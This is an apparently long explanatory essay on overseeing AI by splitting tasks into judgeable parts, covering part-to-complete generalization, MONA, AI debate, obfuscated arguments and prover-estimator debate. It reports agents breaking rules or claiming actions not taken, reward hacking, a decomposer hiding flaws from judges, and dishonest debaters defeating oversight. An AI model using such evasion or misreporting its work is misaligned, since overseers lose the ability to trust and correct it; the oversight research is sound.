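Models now complete long tasks without anyone dividing the work into tiny steps for them. Claude, for example, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network that the institute had built with no deliberate way in.

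Both tasks tolerate some wrong steps. If Lean rejects a step, the model can write another, and an attacker who reaches a dead end can try a different route. In the Hanoi test, one bad move counts as failure. Meyerson and colleagues chose such a strict task on purpose, and they acknowledge that many large tasks tolerate some errors and that a short program would solve the puzzle. Reliability is therefore a weaker reason for small pieces than the million-step run suggests, at least where a model can detect its own mistakes. But models are least able to do that on tasks that a supervisor can't judge, which are the tasks where people would want the pieces checked.

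### What gets lost in small pieces

In the Hanoi puzzle, everything that matters for the next move fits in a few lines. A contract is different. Clause 2 may define "the Fee" and clause 40 may double it, so nobody can judge clause 40 alone. The decomposer can copy the definitions into every piece, but then the judge reads them again and again. Suppose a contract has 900 pages apart from 10 pages of definitions that every piece needs:

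| Size of each piece | Number of pieces | Pages to read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pages | 9 | 990 |
| 10 pages | 90 | 1,800 |
| 1 page | 900 | 9,900 |

With one-page pieces, more than 90% of the reading is repetition. There are also 900 verdicts to get right instead of 9.

Smaller pieces are also harder to recombine. If each piece covers one clause, combining them requires knowing which clauses amend which others and which sums belong to the same year. The judge may find every piece trivial even though most of the difficulty is now in combining them, which no piece covers. A mistake there can make the final answer wrong even if every piece is correct.

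For these reasons, Mai and colleagues (2025) propose subtasks near human-level difficulty rather than the smallest possible ones. A subtask that takes a competent person an hour can include its own context and leaves fewer connections to make afterwards. But the judge is most likely to err on subtasks near the limit of their ability. Nobody has measured the best size, and it will differ between a judge who reads carefully for an hour and one who skims.

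### Splitting only after a failure

A decomposer can split one task into subtasks of different sizes. In *ADaPT* (2023), Prasad, Koller and colleagues have a model attempt the whole task first. If it fails, a planner splits the task, and the same procedure applies to each part, down to a set depth. Subtasks therefore become smaller where the task is harder, and no one has to predict which parts those will be.

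The method depends on detecting failures, and in ADaPT the model that attempts the task also reports whether it succeeded. If the model misses a breach in a 900-page contract and reports success, the contract never gets split. For oversight, it would make more sense to split a piece whenever the judge cannot reach a verdict on it, though a piece would still go unsplit if the judge were confident but wrong.

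In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) have the model decide whether to split a problem before trying to solve it. The model either lists subproblems or replies that the problem is a single unit. The software repeats this step for each subproblem, then has the model solve the units and merge the solutions level by level.

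Subproblems can refer to one another. In one example, the task is to replace each of the words Lucy, Abdou and Olivier with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The model labels the replacement step P-1 and writes the next subproblem as "reverse the list" followed by a reference to P-1. It splits P-1 into three questions about word length and one about adding 1 to the results. The software works out that P-1 has to be solved first and puts its solution, [5, 6, 8], in place of the reference. The reversed list is [8, 6, 5], so the answer is [8, 6]. The three word lengths don't depend on each other, so the model can find them in parallel.

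A subproblem never includes the text of the larger problem it came from. This keeps each call short however deep the splitting goes, but the subproblem's description has to include everything the solver needs. A judge who can't see the whole problem would require the same.

Splitting adds two steps that can go wrong, the split and the merge. Suppose each succeeds 98% of the time and a task divides into four parts. If the model gets the whole task right 80% of the time and each part 97%, splitting raises accuracy to about 85% ($0.98 \times 0.97^4 \times 0.98$). On an easier task, where the model gets the whole task right 95% of the time and each part 99%, splitting lowers accuracy to about 92%.

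Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use *transition point* for the difficulty at which splitting a task starts to outperform not splitting it. They found one in each of three experiments with Llama 3 70B, in which the competing methods used a similar amount of computation. When the task was to join one letter from each word in a list and the prompts contained examples of that task, the transition point was between 20 and 50 words. When the task was slightly reworded and the prompts contained only general examples, it was between 10 and 20 words. When the task was to replace the words in a list with their lengths and reverse the list, it was between 5 and 7 words.

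These transition points are based on the solver's accuracy. A stronger solver would probably have higher transition points and stop splitting sooner, as happened in training when models rewarded for right answers gave up useful splits and solved problems directly. A judge's transition point could be much lower, because a piece that the solver no longer needs to split may still be too long for a person to check.

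The merging prompt also allows the model to correct mistakes it finds in the solved parts. This helps accuracy but complicates supervision, because the final answer may then depend on changes that the judge never approved.

### New ideas and taste

Some tasks contain one piece that is as hard as the whole. For example, a proof may depend on an unexpected construction. Once someone has found it, the rest divides easily into lemmas, but "find a construction that works" is hardly smaller than "prove the theorem". Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such insights from execution and expect that voting can't remove all the uncertainty in them. If a program can check the result, though, the supervisor doesn't need the piece to be small.

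Taste is harder for the judge to assess. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines it as judgement about which of two directions is better when the outcome appears only in later work. A hastily written program and a clean one may pass the same tests, and the clean one's advantage shows only when people start to change it. Splitting the program into functions and checking each one doesn't reveal that advantage, because there is no mistake to find yet. The paper measures taste by letting both directions run to completion and counting how often a model had picked the one that did better, but a supervisor who must decide before then can't use that result.

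Choosing between research proposals needs this kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread the text. After discussion, researchers' strongly confident preferences agreed with the other pair's 68% of the time.

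The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which confidence was strong and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would match the label on 77% of these. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%, and almost all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leaders on general agent tests, so doing well at other tasks does not seem to guarantee this skill.

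The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do relative to the models, because the labels came from researchers who had talked to a colleague, while the models judged alone. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

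Collecting more votes from the same model would not necessarily help. A score of 60% could mean that the model picks the right proposal 60% of the time on every pair, in which case a majority vote over many samples would bring the score close to 100%. But if the model consistently picks the right proposal in 60% of the pairs and the wrong one in the rest, more votes would leave the score at 60%.

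One could try to split the decision into choosing a good question and choosing a good way to study it, but the evidence conflicts on which part is harder for models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The models were reasonably good at finding the directions that researchers went on to pursue and much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading researcher's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. The fields and the measures differ, so both results may be right.

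Narrower questions are not always easier for a model to judge. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the test set-up could produce very different verdicts on whether an idea is new, even though that question seems more definite than whether the idea is good.

The evidence is more favourable for experimental work. Hall and Myers cite analyses of "experimental research taste" according to which models now exceed a human expert baseline at directing their own research. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators expects developers to keep improving models' taste in research with measurable results, but is unsure how much of this improvement will carry over to questions without a measurable answer. If little does, splitting a task will leave the supervisor with one subtask, choosing the direction, that neither a solver nor a judge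 handles well.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

A task that needs knowledge from several fields may be too broad for any one expert to judge, and splitting it may not help if the evidence has to be read together. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* keeps such a task whole and asks experts to rule out wrong answers instead of giving the right one. For example, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

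The method applies to questions with $K$ possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the software asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the answer is known. If the specialist says no, one option is ruled out, which allows a weaker test where a model passes if it avoids that option and fails if it chooses it.

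A model that gives a wrong answer will choose the excluded option only once in $K-1$ times on average, because the exclusion is equally likely to fall on any wrong option. If $q$ is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, its true accuracy $A$ is therefore

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

If there are four options and a model avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, we can calculate that its accuracy is $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$ without anyone knowing the right answers.

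Exclusions carry less information than answers, so the estimate needs more of them. Matching the precision of $n$ known answers takes $n\,(1 + (K-2)/A)$ exclusions, which is almost four times as many in this example and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

The researchers created the specialists' replies from known answers, so the experiments contain no human errors. On a set of medical abstracts, exclusions alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels, and the estimate varied widely between runs. Adding a few known answers to the exclusions made the estimates vary less. The researchers also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise several model calls, and the resulting systems beat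 hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

A supervisor can use this method to learn how often a model is right, which is enough to compare models or train them, but not whether a particular diagnosis is right. To check a particular diagnosis, the supervisor could ask every specialist about the same patient and see which option none of them ruled out. This would split the judgement by field of knowledge, and it works only if the true answer is among the options and no specialist wrongly excludes it.

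Some open-ended problems can take this form. When a website fails, the engineers responsible for payments, logins and the database can each say whether the fault lies in their part. The researchers acknowledge that the method breaks down when there is no list of options or when the right answer is unclear. A choice between two promising research proposals has only two options, but no specialist's field would settle which one to rule out.

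## Whether sound parts make a sound whole

A lawyer can be right about all 200 contracts and still end up with a wrong list, as the two $600,000 contracts showed, so acceptable parts don't guarantee an acceptable whole. Mai and colleagues rely instead on a hypothesis about what a model learns, which is called part-to-complete generalization. The hypothesis is that a decomposer trained on verdicts about the parts will combine them in ways people would accept, even though nobody judged whether the whole was acceptable. They think this is likely to hold to some extent, because a model that has seen many verdicts on parts may work out what the judge wants.

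One could measure the hypothesis as a share:

$$P(\text{whole acceptable} \mid \text{every part acceptable})$$

The share can't be 100% for every possible decomposer. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden result alone, can sometimes reach it together. The proof needs only two abilities and a forbidden result that requires both. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades. In 42.6% of records of AI agents using several tools, at least one step needed more than one earlier result. This suggests that such combinations are common, but doesn't show how often they do harm.

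### Three kinds of generalization

Two better-known hypotheses also concern models that go beyond their supervision. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes *weak-to-strong generalization* as training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and testing whether it can outperform its supervisor. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a model learns from human annotations on easier competition problems how to evaluate solutions, then scores candidate solutions to harder ones.

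| | What the supervisor judges | What the model must get right on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Whole tasks, with many mistakes | The same kind of task, without copying the mistakes |
| Easy-to-hard | Easier whole tasks | Harder whole tasks |
| Part-to-complete | Parts of hard tasks | The combination of the parts |

For the contract review, weak-to-strong training might use complete lists of breaches marked by a trainee who makes many errors. Easy-to-hard training might use reviews of five one-page contracts, which the lawyer can judge as a whole. Mai and colleagues object that both approaches need a supervisor who can say something useful about at least some whole tasks, whereas a decomposer can produce parts the supervisor can judge. But their approach gives the model no feedback on whether a combination is acceptable. Even easy tasks can teach a model something about combining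 parts that it can't learn from the parts separately, for example if two of the five short contracts are with the same supplier.

### Twelve tables for one dinner

Mai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The agent has one function that asks a guest for their preferred restaurants, one that finds a restaurant that suits everybody, and one that books a table at a given restaurant.

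Suppose four guests each name three restaurants, and only a Greek one is on all four lists. A good program asks all the guests, finds the Greek restaurant and books one table. A bad program books a table at every restaurant as soon as a guest names it, and looks for the overlap afterwards. It makes 12 bookings, four of them at the Greek restaurant. (In the paper's version, the bad program also keeps only the last guest's list, which is a separate mistake.)

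A judge who examines the three functions one at a time will correctly approve them all. The booking function does what it should, and nothing in it determines how often it runs. Both programs use the same functions and differ only in the recomposition, so looking at which abilities the agent combines wouldn't distinguish them either.

### A right answer and an unacceptable action

The contract review produces a wrong list, which a verifier with the correct list will catch. The bad dinner program does get the group a table at a restaurant everyone likes, so if the verifier checks only for that, the program earns the same final reward as the good one. The verifier would also have to count the bookings, and somebody would have to think of that in advance. The human-level model can't catch this problem because it judges only the parts.

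Checks on results miss a lot of unacceptable behaviour in practice. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models doing customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company rule, inventing a policy or claiming an action the agent had not taken. When the researchers counted only successes without a violation, no model completed more than 24% of the tasks in all four attempts. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, and the researchers found contradictions in the benchmark. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke a procedural rule in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect score.

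A judge who saw the offending step could have caught many of these violations, so the two studies support checking the parts as well as the result. But they don't measure how often an agent causes harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable, as in the dinner example.

### Three proposed remedies

Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make good combinations more likely. They have not tested any of them.

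A developer could restrict how the decomposer may combine parts, for example to a fixed sequence or a tree. Mai and colleagues point out that a ban on loops inside other loops would have excluded the bad dinner program, which goes through the guests and, for each guest, through the restaurants. However, a program could still make the 12 bookings without breaking the ban, by collecting all 12 names in one loop and booking them in a second loop that runs after it. A rule that the program may book only once would prevent this, but someone would have to know beforehand that bookings were the danger. Restrictions can also rule out good solutions. The simplest way to find suppliers with a common owner is to compare every supplier with every other, which takes a loop inside a loop.

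A second remedy is to use subtasks near human-level difficulty, the size that Mai and colleagues prefer. If "find a restaurant everyone likes and book a table there" were a single subtask, the judge would see the choice and the booking together and would notice the extra tables. Larger subtasks prevent failures whose causes fit within one subtask. They don't help with the two $600,000 contracts, since the lawyer can't take in both at once. They also make the judge's verdicts less reliable.

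The last suggestion is to have the human-level model judge a summary of the complete solution. This is the only remedy that involves looking at the whole. The model would probably reject a summary that mentions 12 bookings, but it would accept "booked a table at the restaurant all four guests like", which is also true. A fixed program could instead list every booking, payment and message, so that the check doesn't depend on what the decomposer chooses to mention. That list would expose the extra tables but not the mistake in the pair of contracts, which involves no action.

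Mai and colleagues accept that verdicts on summaries will be imperfect, and hope that weak-to-strong generalization will let the decomposer learn the judge's intended standard. The proposal would then depend on two uncertain kinds of generalization instead of one. It would also train the decomposer on a judge's assessment of work too complex for that judge, which splitting the task was supposed to avoid.

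### Do more checks leave fewer loopholes?

Mai and colleagues' argument that many checks make loopholes harder to exploit requires independent checks, which one model doing all the judging can't provide. But suppose the checks were independent, and that the judge accepted every good part and rejected each bad one 80% of the time. The chance of a loophole getting through would depend on how many bad parts it needed:

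| Bad parts needed | Chance that every part passes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 100% |

The argument works for loopholes that need several bad parts. The 12 bookings need no bad parts, so checking the parts can't prevent them, no matter how many parts there are or how good the judge is. Training may even favour loopholes of this kind, because it discourages the other kind and leaves these with their full reward. Splitting a task can also disable a check that worked on the whole task. According to *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), breaking a task into subtasks can keep a model from recognising the intent behind it.

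*MONA* (2025) describes a way to remove the incentive instead. For each step, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Training does not pass any reward for later results back to earlier steps. If the agent books tables at every restaurant the first guest names, its reward for doing so depends on whether the overseer approves, not on whether the dinner succeeds. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to learn a long strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, although the agent can still exploit the overseer's mistakes about single steps.

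The Bonn proposal also rewards the decomposer for the final result, so the decomposer can be rewarded for combinations of parts that no judge has approved. Without this reward, the system would be safer in this respect, but the decomposer would lose its main incentive to find splits that people would not have thought of.

### When a program checks the combination

In formal mathematics, nobody has to assume that good parts make a good whole, because a proof assistant checks the combination too. Suppose the task is to prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$. A decomposer could split it into three lemmas (smaller statements that help prove a larger one):

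1. Every whole number is even or odd.
2. If $n$ is even, $n^2+n$ is even.
3. If $n$ is odd, $n^2+n$ is even.

If the decomposer omits the third lemma, a solver can still prove the other two correctly, but Lean will reject the combined proof because it doesn't cover the odd numbers. The contract review has no comparable check to catch a supplier's name that the parts leave out.

DeepSeek has used splits like this to train a model. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a large general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, planned each proof in ordinary language and wrote the plan in Lean as a series of lemmas, with placeholders for their proofs. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to prove the lemmas one by one and could use the earlier ones as assumptions. When it had proved them all, software combined their proofs into a proof of the original theorem.

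The researchers selected problems that the small model couldn't solve in one go, even though it could prove all of their lemmas. This gave them hundreds of examples that paired a plan with a complete proof. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other.

During this training, the proofs often departed from the planned lemmas, much as solutions in Liang and colleagues' experiments stopped following their subproblems. Ren and colleagues therefore added a reward early in training for including every planned lemma. The reward improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, whereas requiring headings had lowered accuracy for Liang and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that a lemma in Lean needs a real proof, while a model can put anything under a heading.

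The finished model solved 88.9% of a set of competition-level problems with up to 8,192 attempts at each, but only 49 of 658 harder problems from the Putnam university competition. Newer models have done far better.

Ren and colleagues collected their examples in a way that resembles the Bonn proposal, using a strong decomposer, a weaker solver and a verifier that follows fixed rules. But a proof only has to be valid to be acceptable. It can't contain the equivalent of 11 unnecessary bookings, except perhaps some wasted lines.

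### Thirty thousand theorems

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that sound parts can be combined on a very large scale. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which.

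The platform checked each proof separately and took the theorems that proof relied on as given. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains, two theorems that relied on each other could therefore both pass even though neither had been proved. When the last piece passed, one of the agents told the project's readers not to call Fermat's Last Theorem formalized yet, because an independent recheck still had to recompile everything and look for circular dependencies.

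The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project. That build fails if any placeholder remains or if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second proof checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted every step. Even in mathematics, approving each part separately did not guarantee that the whole proof was sound, but a program could check the whole. Building the whole proof from scratch takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

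The project also shows why mistakes about the parts matter less when a program checks the whole. The agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewer had reasoned about one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on the proof. The error still wouldn't have reached the final theorem, whereas a wrong verdict in the contract review goes straight into the list.

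The project is weaker evidence that models can split unfamiliar tasks well. The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so mathematicians had already worked out the main steps.

### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a statement follows from its axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The meaning was easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, and a separate tool confirmed that Claude had proved exactly the statement in a reference file. The intermediate results need more care because those named after well-known theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others cover only the cases this proof needs. A mathematician who relied on a name without reading the statement could assume too much.

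Reading statements can take a lot of work when a project has many definitions. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Auguste Poiroux, who worked with an AI agent on another project, calls this reading an important part of human supervision. Poiroux's team checked the critical Lean statements by hand and revised the plain-language versions that didn't match them.

People also have to know which parts of the software a proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny, bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. When compiled, one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave a result that differed from its logical definition. This produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The fault lay outside the core that checks proofs, and Lean's list of the proof's axioms included an extra one for trusting compiled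 code. Anyone who read that list could have spotted the problem, and the final Fermat build would have rejected the proof automatically.

A company could also state its payment rule formally, as a requirement that payments to each supplier total no more than $1 million a year. An argument that covered each contract only separately would then fail the check. But people would still have to decide whether two firms with the same parent company count as one supplier, and the lawyer would still have to confirm the figures taken from each contract. Nobody knows how to write the formal statement for a question such as how much a set of experiments shows about a model's safety.

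### Training on parts or on wholes

If good parts led to good wholes, training a model on the parts of hard problems should prepare it well for the full problems. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) compared training on subtasks with training on full problems in mathematics. They had GPT-4o-mini break hard problems and their solutions into two or three subtasks each, which produced 67,328 subtask solutions from the same material as 42,274 full solutions. They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate one set or the other, and replaced a varying share of the correct solutions with wrong ones.

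Training on full solutions worked better than training on subtask solutions on all five tests of hard problems. Even when 90% of the full solutions had wrong final answers, training on them worked better on several tests than training on subtask solutions that were all correct. Training on subtasks was also more sensitive to errors. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy varied by 9.4 percentage points depending on the share of wrong subtask solutions, compared with 4.6 points for full solutions.

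The "90% wrong" figure overstates how faulty the solutions were, because a solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly correct steps. In the samples of wrong solutions that He et al. read, only 11.7% of GPT-4o-mini's steps were faulty, compared with 62.6% for Command-R, an older model. Training on Command-R's full solutions gave worse results than training on subtasks in four of the five tests. A supervisor therefore gains from using whole tasks only if most steps in its supervision are correct.

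The advantage probably arises because a full solution shows how the steps connect, while separate subtasks don't. This is a reason not to assume that a model skilled at the parts will also be skilled at combining them. But the experiment tested whether answers were correct, not whether they were acceptable, and the model learned by imitation instead of from a judge's verdicts. The experiment also had no decomposer to train.

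Using full and subtask solutions together worked slightly better than using full solutions alone. When half the full solutions and a tenth of the subtask solutions were wrong, average accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 35.4% without the subtasks. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because two supposedly different runs have identical scores on all five tests. Feedback on parts has helped elsewhere too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of mathematical reasoning did much better than feedback on the result alone. Those steps belonged to complete solutions, so this is compatible with what He and colleagues found.

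### What a judge of short pieces needs to know

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yan and Lipton study the question mathematically. They assume a person who can judge only short outputs. In one example, an upper-level model chooses the arguments for a long essay, and lower-level models write them out. If the essay has ten arguments of 200 words each, the person can judge a single argument but not the full 2,000 words.

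They prove that numerical scores for the short passages are enough to train both levels, and that the losses from imperfect passages add up instead of multiplying. But the proof makes the strong assumptions that every goal the upper level can set is achievable, and that each passage earns a large bonus for ending exactly where the plan intended, so that the next one starts from the expected place. Even then, the result can only be as good as the available goals allow.

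Most importantly, the value of the whole is defined as the sum of the scores for its steps, and each score depends on the situation at the time. A judge who knew that the group already had a table could give the second booking a low score, which would lower the sum, but a judge who saw only the booking function would have no reason to do so. Similarly, someone judging the second $600,000 contract would have to know about the first. The proof therefore suggests that a judge of parts may not need to see the whole, but does need to know the relevant effects of the earlier parts.

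Yan and Lipton prove, however, that if the person can only say which of two passages is better, these comparisons may not be enough, no matter how many there are. The person might choose the better of two versions of the first argument and the better of two versions of the second, but this doesn't show which argument is worth including, so somebody has to compare outlines as well.

When comparing outlines, the person could either consider how well the current models would write each argument or imagine every argument written perfectly. Imagining perfect arguments takes less effort but needs more data. Halving the error that comes from the passages takes about 16 times as many passage comparisons with this method, but 4 times as many if the person considers how well the current models would write.

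An outline of the bad dinner program would be short, and any judge would object to it. So when a plan is readable, showing it to the judge is an easy precaution. But the plan for a task beyond human ability may be too complex to judge.

### How to measure the hypothesis

Nobody appears to have measured part-to-complete generalization directly. The mAI alignment lab lists it as a central question of its project, and Mai and colleagues suggest testing it with *sandwiching*, named for using a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. As *AGISF Week 4* explains, the non-experts try to get good work out of a model that has the necessary skills but may not use them as intended, and the experts then evaluate the result. This lets researchers test a method of oversight while people can still tell whether it worked.

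Anthropic tried the design in its 2022 study with two sets of questions, one on academic subjects and one on long texts that people had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without help. But they worked on whole questions, so the study did not test combining separately approved parts.

Mai and colleagues would test the hypothesis by having a non-expert give feedback only on partial solutions, in tasks where an agent takes risky actions in an expert's field. Suppose a decomposer trained this way handles 1,000 purchasing tasks, and the non-expert approves every part in 800 of them. Experts then review those 800 and find a bad part in 100, which the non-expert approved by mistake. In the other 700, every part is sound, but the experts reject the complete result in 70. The measured share of acceptable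 results among tasks with only sound parts would then be 90%.

That number would mean little without the same model's score before it received any feedback on parts. If that score were already 90%, the training would have added nothing. If it were 75%, the model would have learned something about acceptable combinations from verdicts on parts alone. The researchers would also need to vary the final-answer reward, because penalizing wrong answers could produce the same improvement. And the experts would have to examine what the agent did as well as what it delivered, or they would approve the dinner with 12 tables.

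Even a good result would cover only tasks that experts can judge as a whole, while the proposal is meant for tasks that nobody can. In those tasks, the parts may combine in much more complicated ways than in the test.

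## Checking subtasks when the decomposer is not trusted

A decomposer could leave the suppliers' names out of the contract questions by mistake, but one that gains from a wrong result can search for the split that best hides the problem. It may have learned to do this just because training rewarded it for getting approval. The fifth premise is that checking the subtasks still works against such a decomposer.

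### A second model that looks for the flaw

One safeguard is to train a second model to find fault with the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue in short statements while a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into subclaims and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

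*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library the program uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

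This leaves the judge very little work. If every claim splits into ten and there are six levels, the full argument has a million pieces, and the judge looks at one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that a judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of a debate about a calculation with $s$ elementary steps. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

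Debate has also had some success in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a single model trained on a judge model's scores for mathematics problems kept gaining reward while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect. The problems had known answers, and the paper leaves tasks without automatic checks to future work. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate gave better results than one-sided advice only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

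### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often avoid losing by using an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody has published a practical way to find them. The debater splits the claim into ten subclaims: that there is no factor in the first tenth of the possible range, none in the second, and so on. The opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't tell which.

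Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But they also give a general construction in logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. The debater doesn't know which one either, so even a method that extracted everything the debater knew would not locate the error.

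For ordinary questions, the debater looks for a subclaim that would support its answer and that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support its answer.

The judge cannot reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects an error but can't find it, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the probabilities that the two sides gave any single step differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater in these arguments, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws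 in the dishonest arguments, so it is unclear how often the tactic would work.

The same problem affects iterated amplification, where a split can include questions that the model can't answer. It would also affect the Bonn proposal. If a decomposer produced the 1,024 statements as subtasks and the solver accepted them all, even a perfect judge would reward 1,023 of them. The verifier would withhold the final reward during training, but on a task without a verifier, the result would look almost perfect.

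Writing out the whole argument for a person to check does not always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for a model can become far too long when broken into steps small enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it has many flaws.

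### Probabilities instead of accusations

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published in 2025, removes the need to locate the flaw. The *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. A person judges the final subclaim. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of that error. It also earns a reward for showing that the estimator's probabilities at one level don't fit those at the level above.

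Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator predicts exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

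The estimator could use the same method to attack a correct argument. If 100 steps must all hold, it can claim a 50% chance of a mistake somewhere and spread that evenly over the steps. Each step then has a 99.5% chance of being right, and an honest prover can never show an error of more than half a point. To protect honest provers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is *stable*. Whenever each subanswer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the combined answer must satisfy

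$$P(\text{combined answer wrong}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn this, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives $\rho = 4$. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, $\rho$ is 100.

An honest prover may lose if its correct argument is unstable. The stability assumption therefore limits how many true claims the method can establish, but it doesn't make false claims easier to defend. The prover needs to find only one stable way to split the claim, though it must also know the right answers to its own subclaims.

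The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per split, so going from 5 subclaims to 10 multiplies this factor by about 65,000. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers can't run it.

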